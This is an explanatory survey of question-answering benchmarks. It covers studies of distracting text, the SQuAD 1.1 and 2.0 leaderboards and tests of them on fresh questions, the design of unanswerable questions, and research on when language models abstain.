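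Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested newer models by placing 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. They used four sets of difficult or factual questions that come without a passage. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any set. To measure the effect on individual questions, they asked each one 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 12 points for GPT-5.5 and 53 points for Mistral Large 3, after a correction for chance. Other questions improved, which is why GPT-5.5's average barely moved. The models' step-by-step reasoning was switched off or at its lowest setting for these results, and more reasoning reduced the effect.

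*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines why a meaningless addition can affect a model's output. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues measured the score, before softmax, of "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowered that score by 1.1, which cuts the word's weight in the softmax to about a third. Putting "The capital of France is Paris." in front raised it by 1.8, probably because the sentence demonstrates the pattern. They traced part of the harm to about ten of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Stopping those heads from using the added text recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on four tasks. The models were older open ones with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the largest models may not have equivalent heads.

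The closest modern counterpart of the Jeff Dean sentences is a set of 959 multiple-choice questions in *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Some ask for a state's minimum wage on a given date, such as California's on January 1, 2015. The misleading text is either a true statement about another date, place or person, or a false statement that gives the wrong figure for the date in the question. Both lead to the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested six open models and counted only questions that a model could answer correctly without any text.

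| Text given to the model | Chose the misleading answer |
|---|---|
| True statement about something else, alone | 29.3% |
| The same, with the correct statement | 0.9% |
| False statement, alone | 75.4% |
| The same, with the correct statement | 21.0% |

Jia and Liang always left the correct sentence in the passage, so the comparable figure is the 0.9 percent. The models on this test almost never make the 2017 systems' mistake of choosing a true sentence about the wrong thing when the right one is also there. But the test is easier in some ways. Each statement is a single claim that spells out its date or place, the model picks from five printed options, and it could already answer the question from memory. The models tested are also fairly small. Wang and colleagues used the much stronger GPT-6 Astra to help word some of the statements but did not test it, and they tested no model with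 step-by-step reasoning.

When the misleading text was the only text, one of the six models, OLMo 2, followed the true but irrelevant statement 73 percent of the time. When asked separately, the six models recognized such statements as irrelevant to the question only 62 percent of the time, and even then they sometimes used them. A false statement misled the models 38 percent of the time when it came before the correct one and 4 percent when it came after.

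A sentence chosen to mislead still works well against many current models. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) added one irrelevant sentence to medical exam questions. In one case the correct answer was "smudge cells", and the added sentence was "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers." The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 switched to "teardrop cells". In its written reasoning, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

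Nine open models, including some trained for medicine and some that reason before answering, lost 19 to 32 points on these questions. Hong and colleagues had a separate model write up to 24 candidate sentences for each question and type of distraction, then kept the one that pulled that model furthest toward a wrong option. AddSent selects sentences in a similar way, but it uses the model being tested. The nine models lost 7 to 13 points on an earlier set of similar sentences not selected this way. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the harder questions, and neither found one in which the added sentence changed the right answer.

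The parrot works by resembling one of the answer options, whereas Jeff Dean's jersey resembles the question, and text that resembles the question can still lower the accuracy of even a large model. For *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a document for each question in 11 test sets, on a similar subject but of no help in answering it. On two sets that require facts from several documents, these documents lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4, while unrelated documents lowered it by only about 3 points. On the same two sets, gpt-oss-120b lost under 5 points and about 21 points, respectively. On a third set, of factual questions, the similar documents made almost no difference to Gemini (65.6 to 64.0). Gemini's average drop across all 11 sets, from 77.8 to 48.0, therefore combines very different results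 and is a poor guide to any particular task.

A small amount of similar text can be enough to lower accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models up to 128,000 tokens of text in which one passage contained the answer. The rest was a mix of harmless filler and passages on the same subject that didn't contain the answer. They varied the share of these same-subject passages in the mix from 0 to 100 percent. Accuracy often fell steeply over the first 10 percent and slowly after that. In one typical setting, 58 percent of the total drop in accuracy came from the first 10 percent.

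Their explanation comes from the way a language model distributes attention. Softmax divides a fixed total among all the words in the text, so whatever a distracting passage gains, the others lose. In a simplified form that holds for long texts, the attention left for the passage with the answer is proportional to

1 / (1 + *p* × (*r* − 1))

where *p* is the share of similar passages and *r* is how many times more attention a similar passage attracts than filler does. Suppose that *r* is 30. If similar passages make up a tenth of the text, the right passage keeps 1/3.9 of its original attention, or about 26 percent. If they make up all of it, it keeps 1/30, or about 3 percent. The first tenth therefore costs 74 percent of the attention and the remaining nine tenths only another 22 or so. Gao and colleagues conclude that removing some of the similar passages hardly helps unless nearly all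 of them go. Accuracy doesn't follow attention exactly, but the curves they measured have the same general shape.

Developers now train models on distracting text, as Jia and Liang tried with BiDAF. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, irrelevant documents at first cut the model's accuracy on factual questions by 30 to 40 percent. After its developers trained it on questions with irrelevant text added, the loss was 10 percent. This is a large improvement, but BiDAF's large improvement did not hold when Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence and changed the name. A fair test of the new training would use a kind of distraction that the training examples did not include.

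## The hidden test set, the leaderboard and the check on fresh questions

Stanford ranked teams' systems by their scores on SQuAD's hidden test set. The best F1 on version 1.1 reached 95.7 in July 2021, compared with 51.0 for Stanford's own program on version 1.0 in 2016. Teams competed on the same questions throughout, so some of that gain could have come from fitting those questions. In 2020 Miller and colleagues tested this by running over 100 of the submitted systems on new questions they had collected. The systems did nearly as well on new questions about Wikipedia, but much worse on questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

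### Why researchers adopted SQuAD

SQuAD was large and free to use. Anyone can download the training and development sets under a Creative Commons license, which lets people copy and adapt the data if they credit the source and share their changes on the same terms. Stanford also provides its scoring script and a sample file of answers in the right format, so a research group can score its system on the development set with one command and get the same score Stanford would.

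Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted SQuAD to become a shared target. Their 2016 paper began by citing ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked, as large datasets that had advanced their fields. They also published the code for their experiments.

SQuAD was simple enough for students to work with. In early 2017 Stanford held a SQuAD competition in CS224N, its course on language processing with neural networks, which Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) describe in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*. In four weeks, 162 teams of one to three students built systems, and many passed an EM of 60 and an F1 of 70. The best student system had an F1 of 77.5, which would have put it in the top three of the public leaderboard three months earlier. Two years later, the course's standard project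 used the newer SQuAD 2.0 (*CS 224N Default Final Project*, 2019).

SQuAD also became a common test for pretrained language models, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text before researchers train them briefly on a particular task. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced Google's BERT model, reports results on 11 tasks, including both versions of SQuAD. To adapt the model to SQuAD, Google's researchers added only two lists of numbers to the network, used to score where an answer starts and ends. This training took about half an hour on one of Google's AI chips and gave an F1 of 91.0 on the development set.

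Google's researchers also used SQuAD to test whether BERT did better when it could use the words on both sides of each position. A small BERT that could do so had an F1 of 87.9 on the development set, while one that could use only the words to the left had 77.8. The gap makes sense because the words after a possible answer often help show whether it is correct.

### How a submission worked

Teams submitted their programs instead of a file of answers. They used CodaLab, an online platform for running and sharing computational experiments, and the process had four steps:

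1. A team uploads its code and trained model to CodaLab.
2. It sets up a job that answers the public development questions. The job consists of the code and data, a packaged copy of the software they need, and the command that starts the program.
3. Stanford runs the same job again with the hidden test set in place of the development set.
4. The scoring script marks the answers, and the leaderboard page collects the scores from CodaLab.

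Because the team never sees the test questions, it can't answer them by hand or train on them. Rajpurkar and colleagues also expected that having the submitted programs would let them combine several systems into a stronger one and rerun old systems on new test sets.

Stanford used a simpler method for its 2019 class project, in which students received the test questions and sent back a file of answers. Using the secret test set would have revealed its questions, so the staff split the official development set in half and used one half as the class test. Because the answers to those questions were public, a student could have trained on them. The staff therefore added a small number of new questions with unpublished answers. A much lower score on the new questions than on the others would have revealed that a student had trained on the public answers.

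A secret test set does not rule out overfitting, because each submission still reveals a score. Suppose a system would get 80 percent of all such questions exactly right. On a sample of 9,533 questions, chance typically moves its score by about 0.4 points. A team that submitted 100 equally good versions and reported only the best could expect a score about one point too high, if the versions made independent errors. But versions of the same system share most of their errors, so the gain from luck would be smaller. CodaLab's documentation describes a setting that limits how often each user can submit, with five times a day as the example.

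A whole field can also overfit to a test set. Researchers adopt the designs that scored well on the leaderboard and drop the others, so the test set influences even systems submitted only once. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

### The scores from 2016 to 2021

The table shows some of the systems that set a new record F1 on the version 1.1 test set, with their dates and scores from Stanford's leaderboard. The first row is the program the Stanford group built and tested on version 1.0.

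| Date | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression, Stanford | 51.0 |
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM, Singapore Management University | 70.7 |
| November 2016 | Dynamic Coattention Networks (ensemble), Salesforce | 80.4 |
| November 2017 | BiDAF with pretrained word representations (ensemble), Allen Institute for AI | 87.4 |
| September 2018 | nlnet (ensemble), Microsoft | 91.7 |
| October 2018 | BERT (ensemble), Google | 93.2 |
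| May 2019 | XLNet, Google and Carnegie Mellon | 95.1 |
| April 2020 | LUKE, Studio Ousia and partners | 95.4 |
| July 2021 | ANNA, LG | 95.7 |

The record rose by 29 points in the first five months and by another 11 over almost two years. BERT then added 1.5 points, nine days after the previous record. From May 2019 to July 2021 the record rose by only 0.6 points.

*ANNA* (2022) reports a lead over LUKE of 0.4 points of EM, or 40 questions, and 0.3 points of F1. On a test of this size, chance can move an EM of about 90 by 0.6 points in either direction. Comparing two systems on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but the lead is still too small to show that ANNA is the better system.

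By then, few teams were still submitting systems for version 1.1. Stanford's leaderboard lists more than 60 entries from 2018, about 25 from 2019, seven from 2020 and one, ANNA, from 2021. A 2024 copy of the page shows no later entries. Some of the competition had moved to version 2.0, but its leaderboard received only three entries in 2022 and three in 2023, the last on 29 September 2023. As of March 2025, the leaderboard's source code had last changed in October 2023, according to its Ecosyste.ms catalog page, *Visually Explore the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*.

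The test had become saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for it to distinguish them. The last three record holders already matched practiced human readers, and most of LUKE's answers counted as wrong under exact match were acceptable, so a better system had little room to score higher. But the same systems still made many errors on other kinds of text that people could read without difficulty.

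### Four new test sets

Miller and colleagues used Stanford's original code to build four new test sets. They changed the source of the passages but kept the instructions, the screens and the requirements for workers. They raised the pay to $9.60 an hour to allow for inflation.

| Test set | Source of the passages | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 48 more articles from the same list of 10,000 | 7,938 |
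| New York Times | 797 articles from 2015 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | 1,969 posts from January 2016 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | 1,909 reviews of home and kitchen products | 9,885 |

For the Wikipedia set, they used each article's text from around SQuAD's release in June 2016, in case Wikipedia's language had changed since. They also chose passages about as long as SQuAD's, and joined some newspaper paragraphs together because newspaper paragraphs are short. One New York Times passage quotes someone from a large family who mentions Robert F. Kennedy's "11 kids", and the question is how many children Kennedy had.

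They then ran the teams' CodaLab submissions unchanged, with the same trained networks and settings. Rajpurkar and colleagues had hoped in 2017 that submissions would be reused this way.

A system can score lower on a new test for several reasons. Let *S* be the old test set and *D* the full population of questions it was drawn from, meaning every question the same process could have produced. Let *S*′ and *D*′ be the same for the new test. If F(*S*) is a system's score on *S*, then

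F(*S*) − F(*S*′) = [F(*S*) − F(*D*)] + [F(*D*) − F(*D*′)] + [F(*D*′) − F(*S*′)]

The terms F(*D*) and F(*D*′) cancel, so the equation always holds. Miller and colleagues write it in terms of a system's losses, but with scores a drop is a positive number. The three parts are:

- The adaptivity gap, F(*S*) − F(*D*), is the amount by which the old test flatters a system because researchers made choices based on its results.
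- The distribution gap, F(*D*) − F(*D*′), is the effect of moving to a different kind of question or text.
- The generalization gap, F(*D*′) − F(*S*′), is the luck of the draw in the new sample. On the new Wikipedia set, it is usually within about 0.6 points of F1.

Nobody can measure F(*D*) or F(*D*′) directly, because that would take an unlimited supply of questions. But new passages from the same Wikipedia list should keep the distribution gap small, so a large drop in score on them would point to overfitting. If there is no such drop, larger drops on other kinds of text must come mainly from the difference in text.

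### New questions about Wikipedia

On the new Wikipedia questions, the systems' average F1 was 1.5 points lower than on the original test set, and 95 percent of the systems were within 2.7 points of their old score. Human readers also scored lower, with 95.1 on the development set and 92.4 on the new questions. The readers had not been tuned to SQuAD's test set, so their drop suggests that the new questions are slightly harder, or that their reference answers are harder to match. Either could explain the systems' drop without any overfitting.

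Miller and colleagues found that systems' scores on the old and new tests fell on a nearly perfect straight line, with each additional point on the old test corresponding to 0.92 points on the new one. If systems had overfit to the old test, the later ones should have suffered most, because their builders had the most earlier results to learn from. Scores on the new questions would then have leveled off while scores on the old ones kept rising.

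The slope is slightly below 1, so the best systems lost a little more than the weaker ones. XLNet fell by 2.7 points and a version of BiDAF by 0.7. A slightly lower ceiling on the new questions explains this better than mild overfitting does, because human readers started from the same score as XLNet and fell by the same amount.

The development set was more exposed than the test set, since its answers are public and researchers test on it constantly. Even so, scores on the two sets matched closely for all but three entries. These were two versions of Common-sense Governed BERT-123 and one entry called XLNET-123++, and all three had trained on the development questions.

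XLNET-123++ gained nothing from this on the hidden test set. Its F1 on Stanford's leaderboard is 94.90, slightly below the 94.93 of its sister system, XLNET-123. A ranking based on the development set would probably have overstated all three systems, which is a strong argument for keeping a test set secret.

### Newspapers, Reddit and product reviews

The other three test sets gave very different results. The table shows the average drop in F1 from the original SQuAD questions, for the systems and for the people who took the same tests.

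| New test set | Systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Averages hide differences between systems. These are some of the individual F1 scores on Amazon reviews:

| | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
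| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |

Progress on SQuAD carried over to the Amazon reviews. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on the reviews, so the stronger systems' scores usually fell less. But XLNet, which matched people on SQuAD, was more than 10 points behind them on the reviews.

XLNet and XLNET-123 were 0.2 points apart on SQuAD but four points apart on Amazon reviews. On the New York Times questions, XLNet lost almost 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match, far more than XLNET-123 or other systems with similar SQuAD scores. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual punctuation characters, but converting them to plain ones did not help, and the cause is unknown.

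They also tested whether Reddit and Amazon were so hard for the systems because the new sets contained more of the answer types that systems find difficult. They calculated each system's F1 for every type of answer in SQuAD, then averaged those scores according to how common each type was in the new set. For example, a system that scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places would get 87.5 on an equal mix, and 82.5 if 70 percent of the answers were places. For Reddit, this method predicted a drop of 2 to 3 points, but the actual drop was 14.

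Two similar calculations did no better. One used syntactic divergence, the difference in grammar between a question and the sentence that answers it, and predicted a drop of 1.9 points on Reddit. The other used the kind of reasoning required and explained almost none of the drop, even though about 20 percent of the sampled Reddit questions and 19 percent of the Amazon ones needed world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage's, compared with 8 percent in SQuAD.

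People's scores fell only slightly, so the new questions were answerable, and crowdworkers followed the same procedure to write all four sets. The most likely cause of the networks' drops is therefore the style and subject matter of the text, although nobody has identified which features are responsible. The networks had learned to answer questions from edited encyclopedia articles, whereas people have read many other kinds of writing.

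Training on more varied data sometimes helped. Delphi, a system trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets, beat every SQuAD-only system on the Reddit and Amazon questions but still scored well below people. Several other systems with the same kind of training were no more robust than those trained on SQuAD alone.

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues extended the experiment to more than 350 models and 15 test sets besides SQuAD, including the four new ones. Again, most models lost many points, and a model's SQuAD score largely predicted its score elsewhere. A model's size and general design made little difference to this pattern, and two training methods meant to improve robustness did not help.

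The exceptions were language models that answered without training on SQuAD, or with only a few examples in their prompts. For a given SQuAD score, they did better on the other datasets than fully trained systems. The best fully trained system beat the best of these models by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Awadalla and colleagues also trained GPT-style models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples and found that the models became less robust as the number of examples increased. Much of what a system learned from SQuAD's training set was evidently specific to SQuAD.

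### What a leaderboard rank told

A large difference in rank was informative, because the order of the systems changed little on the new Wikipedia questions and a higher score on SQuAD usually meant a higher score on the other texts too. The relationship was weaker when Miller and colleagues ran the same systems on passages to which Jia and Liang had added misleading sentences. The SQuAD score explained 73 percent of the variation in F1 on those passages, compared with 89 percent or more on each of the four new test sets.

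Researchers usually care more about whether a method is good than about one trained network. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021), Liu, Lee and colleagues trained and tested 20 methods published between 2016 and 2020 separately on each of 32 benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order.

| Benchmark compared with SQuAD | Main difference from SQuAD | Tau |
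|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions need facts from several paragraphs | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | News stories; writers saw only summaries | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | People typed the questions into a search engine | 0.84 |
| DROP | Questions need arithmetic or counting | 0.77 |

A tau of 0.92 means that about 8 of the 190 pairs of methods swap order, and a tau of 0.77 means that about 22 do. The focus on SQuAD therefore did not lead the field to methods that worked only on SQuAD. Using 20,000 of SQuAD's training questions was enough to rank the methods in nearly the same order as the full set, with a tau of 0.94.

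All 20 methods had originally been tested on SQuAD, which weakens this evidence. Researchers may have abandoned methods that did badly on SQuAD but would have done well elsewhere, and the sample would not include them. One method in the sample did unusually badly on the CNN fill-in-the-blank questions, and Liu and colleagues suspect that its builders had tailored its text preprocessing to SQuAD.

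A system's rank also didn't show why it did well. Teams could use any public data for training, and *BERT* notes that the top entries of the time had no up-to-date public description. QANet, for example, had improved a good deal since its builders published their paper. Google's researchers therefore trained BERT on another question-answering dataset, TriviaQA, before SQuAD, which added no more than 0.4 points. Combining seven networks in an ensemble helped more, raising F1 on the test set from 91.8 for a single BERT to 93.2. That gain was almost as large as the ensemble's lead over the previous record.

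The leaderboard did not list how much computing each system used either. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimated this from published papers by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. For SQuAD 1.1, it found that the computing used for training rose roughly as performance to the power of 7.7. If performance here means the inverse of the error rate, as it does in the paper's analysis of image recognition, halving the errors took about 200 times (2^7.7) as much computing. The estimate is rough, since few papers reported enough detail and the systems also differed in design. But it means that a team could move up the leaderboard with more hardware as well as with a better method, and the ranking did not distinguish between the two.

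## Questions the passage does not answer: SQuAD 2.0

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage, so a system only has to find the span that fits the question better than the others. It never has to check whether the passage supports that span. Because the softmax probabilities always add up to 1, some span ranks highest even when all of them fit badly.

Rajpurkar and colleagues saw the guarantee that every question has an answer in its passage as one root cause of the weakness Jia and Liang had exposed by adding sentences to the passages. In 2018 they released SQuAD 2.0, which combines the existing questions with 53,775 new ones that their passages do not answer. A system should abstain on the new questions by replying that the passage gives no answer.

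### Writing questions without an answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements to make unanswerable questions hard to spot. The question must be relevant to the passage, because a program could reject one borrowed from an unrelated article by counting shared words. The passage must also contain a plausible wrong answer, a span of the type the question asks for. If the question is which company was founded in 1992, the passage has to mention some company, or a program could reject the question on type alone. Under these requirements, a program cannot rely on picking a phrase of the right type near the question's words, because the passage contains such a phrase whether or not it answers the question.

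One passage, from the article on the Endangered Species Act, lists some other conservation measures: the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It adds that these later laws cost society little and that "little opposition was raised". The crowdworkers' questions include:

- Which laws faced significant opposition? Plausible wrong answer: later laws.
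- What was the name of the 1937 treaty? Plausible wrong answer: Bald Eagle Protection Act.

A reader can reject the first question only by noticing that the passage describes the opposite of what it asks about. The second question asks for a detail that the passage leaves out, and the nearest name in the passage belongs to a law passed three years later.

Each worker took a whole article and wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph, highlighting a plausible wrong answer for each. Workers also saw the paragraph's existing SQuAD questions, so that the new ones would look similar. An example in the instructions starts with the question "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?", replaces the agency with "the local government", and highlights the agency's definition as the wrong answer. At the suggested pace of seven minutes per paragraph and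 pay of $10.50 an hour, five questions cost about 25 cents each, nearly twice as much as the original questions.

| Part of SQuAD 2.0 | Questions | Without an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33% |
| Development set | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50% |
| Test set | 8,862 | 4,332 | 49% |

The training set has a smaller share because 157 of its 442 articles have no unanswerable questions.

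### What makes them unanswerable

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions from the development set and sorted them by the reason the passage gives no answer.

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Hospital pharmacies "have decided to outsource" some work; the question asks what they have never outsourced |
| Opposite word | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let the rainforest spread; the question asks whose extinction made it decline |
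| Name, number or date swapped | 21% | The passage gives a projection from a Third Assessment Report; the question asks about the fourth |
| Conflict with something the passage answers | 15% | The broadcaster BSkyB waived a charge for some subscribers; the question asks what it gave away unconditionally |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, then came back and held it; the question asks after which battle they left for good |
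| Passage doesn't say | 24% | Researchers concluded that *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death; the question asks who discovered *Y. pestis* |
| Answerable after all | 7% | |

Half of the questions come from a negation, an opposite or a swap, small edits one would expect from workers who had an answerable question in front of them and instructions that showed how to alter it. The 24 percent for which the passage simply omits the information needed are more varied. Some have a well-known answer elsewhere (Alexandre Yersin discovered *Y. pestis*), so "unanswerable" in SQuAD 2.0 means only that the passage doesn't answer the question.

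The 7 percent that turned out to be answerable are errors in the data. A system that answers one of them correctly scores 0 on it, because the dataset lists the question as having no answer. If the same share of the test set's "unanswerable" questions can be answered, about 300 are mislabeled, and a perfect reader would score about 96.6 instead of 100. This estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 100 questions, and the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent.

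### When to abstain

SQuAD 2.0 keeps exact match and token F1 for questions that have an answer, and a system that abstains on one of these scores 0. On questions without an answer, abstaining scores 1 on both measures and any other reply scores 0.

These rules determine when a system should abstain. Let *p* be the probability, in the system's estimate, that the passage has no answer. Let *f* be the F1 it can expect from its best span if there is an answer. Then

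expected score from abstaining = *p*

expected score from answering = (1 − *p*) × *f*

The system should abstain when *p* > (1 − *p*) × *f*, which is the same as

*p* > *f* / (1 + *f*)

Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Chance of no answer (*p*) | Expected F1 if there is one (*f*) | Score from answering | Score from abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Answer |
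| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Abstain |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Abstain |

The first two rows have the same chance of no answer, so only the quality of the best span changes the decision. The cut-off for *p* is never above one half. It falls as the best span gets weaker, because a weak span scores poorly even when an answer exists.

Rajpurkar and colleagues used a cruder rule, with the same threshold for every question. Each system abstained when its estimate of *p* passed the threshold, which they set for each system at the value that gave the highest F1 on the development set. This worked slightly better than letting the system choose its most probable reply. They suggest that the reason may be the different proportions of unanswerable questions in the training and test data, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Answerable questions outnumber unanswerable ones two to one in the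 training data, but the two kinds are about equally common in the test set. A system that has learned the training proportions will therefore put the odds of no answer at half their true value. When it estimates *p* at one third, the true figure for a test question is about one half, so the threshold should be lower than the formula suggests.

A system earns credit for abstaining only when the passage has no answer. If the passage does contain the answer but the system can't tell which span it is, abstaining earns 0, the same as a wrong span.

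### Results from 2018 to 2021

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained three existing systems on SQuAD 2.0 and compared their scores with published results for the same designs on version 1.1. DocQA is a network from the Allen Institute for AI, and ELMo is a set of pretrained word representations.

| F1 on the test set | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
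| DocQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 48.9 |

The best system trailed people by 5.4 points on the old version and 23.2 points on version 2.0, although part of the wider gap comes from version 2.0's stricter human score, which is a majority vote. The system scored only 17.4 points more than a program that always abstains. A system that never abstained could score at most 51.1, and with an F1 of 85.8 on the answerable questions it would score about 44, which is worse than always abstaining.

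Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested whether they had needed people to write the unanswerable questions. They made two other datasets automatically, one by pairing each question with a different paragraph from the same article that shared many words with the question, and one by altering questions with the program Jia and Liang had used to generate their added sentences. DocQA with ELMo, trained and tested on each dataset, had an F1 of 83.0 on the first and 89.6 on the second, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. The mismatched paragraphs were often barely relevant to the question, and the program made only a few kinds of change, so a network could learn to recognize them. Irrelevant passages had also been a problem in an earlier dataset built by automatic matching, where 65 percent of the unanswerable questions had no plausible wrong answer in the passage.

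When DocQA with ELMo answered a question labeled unanswerable, its answer exactly matched the wrong answer highlighted by the question writer 54.9 percent of the time. For people, the figure was 46.4 percent. Rajpurkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong answers are good distractors, which is probably right for the systems. The human figure is harder to interpret, because some questions labeled unanswerable did have answers, and some of the people's "errors" may be correct answers to those questions.

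Systems improved quickly, as a selection of Stanford's leaderboard entries shows.

| Date | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | DocQA with ELMo, Allen Institute for AI | 66.3 |
| September 2018 | nlnet, Microsoft | 77.1 |
| November 2018 | BERT, Google | 83.1 |
| March 2019 | BERT with additions (ensemble), Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK | 89.5 |
| September 2019 | ALBERT (ensemble), Google and Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | 92.2 |
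| April 2020 | SA-Net on ALBERT (ensemble), QIANXIN | 93.0 |
| June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble), Ricoh | 93.2 |

The March 2019 entry was the first above the human F1, by 0.02 points, or about two questions. It came less than ten months after the first leaderboard entries, whereas systems had taken 27 months to pass the human F1 on version 1.1. The first single network to pass the human F1 on version 2.0 was Facebook's RoBERTa, in July 2019. Many later entries include a verifier, a component that checks whether the passage supports the chosen span, a check that version 1.1 did not require.

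Some of this progress may be specific to the dataset. The same kind of worker, following the same instructions, wrote both the training and test questions, so a system could learn the workers' typical edits as well as the general skill of checking an answer against a text.

### Testing language models without a passage

Language models like GPT-4 usually answer without a passage, so SQuAD 2.0 tests only part of the problem for them. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, object that its questions are unanswerable only in relation to their passages and could become answerable with more information. They built the SelfAware dataset from questions posted on sites such as Quora. Three analysts, who could use search engines, judged 2,858 of these questions, and the dataset keeps the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. These include whether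 we are alone in the universe and how long $24 will last someone who spends "3 or 5 dollar a week".

SelfAware also has 2,337 answerable questions, 1,487 of them from SQuAD, chosen for their similarity in meaning to the unanswerable ones. A program compares each sentence of a model's reply with a list of sentences that express uncertainty, and counts the reply as uncertain if any pair passes a set level of similarity. The final score is also called F1, but it measures how well the uncertain replies match the unanswerable questions, not shared words. A model that always expressed uncertainty would get about 47.

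GPT-4 scored 75.5 and two human volunteers averaged 84.9, but both figures are rough because they come from samples of only 100 questions. The SQuAD questions are also a doubtful choice for the answerable part. Questions like "What year did Albert die?" can't be answered without the passage, so a model that doesn't have it should say it can't tell. GPT-4 answered only 42.6 percent of SelfAware's answerable questions correctly, so on many of the others it would have done better to express doubt, but the score counts that as a mistake.

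Larger models did better on SelfAware. Two years later, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on *AbstentionBench*, a much broader test, and found that size had almost no effect. The test combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal taste. Others concern events after the model's training, are unclear about what the user wants, or lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?"

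Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often 20 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, abstained when they should have. A smaller language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. Scores ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing information.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24 percent less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. When one of them, s1, had more room to reason, it solved more mathematics problems, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. The models often invented the missing detail, and they gave definite final answers even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. Both kinds of model abstained more often when the prompt listed the situations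 in which they should not answer.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

The mismatch between doubtful reasoning and definite answers also appears inside the models. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. They calculated a margin by taking the highest score of any word that could begin an answer and subtracting the highest score of any word that typically begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin indicates that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6 percent of cases.

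The margin does help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, which would be 0.5 if the margin were uninformative. The average was 0.81, and the lowest figure was 0.64, for the smallest Llama model on SQuAD 2.0. Even so, the models were about to answer 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. They also abstained on 32 percent of the answerable ones, so a general reluctance to abstain can't be the whole problem.

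About 5 percent of a typical model's components account for most of the decision to answer or abstain. Those that push toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push toward abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the effect. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to make the decision from these components instead. Correct decisions rose from 69.2 to 81.4 percent, and wrong abstentions fell from 32 to 12.7 percent. Some of this gain may come from a better cut-off, as with the tuned thresholds of 2018. But the network was also 8.2 points better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, on a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off.

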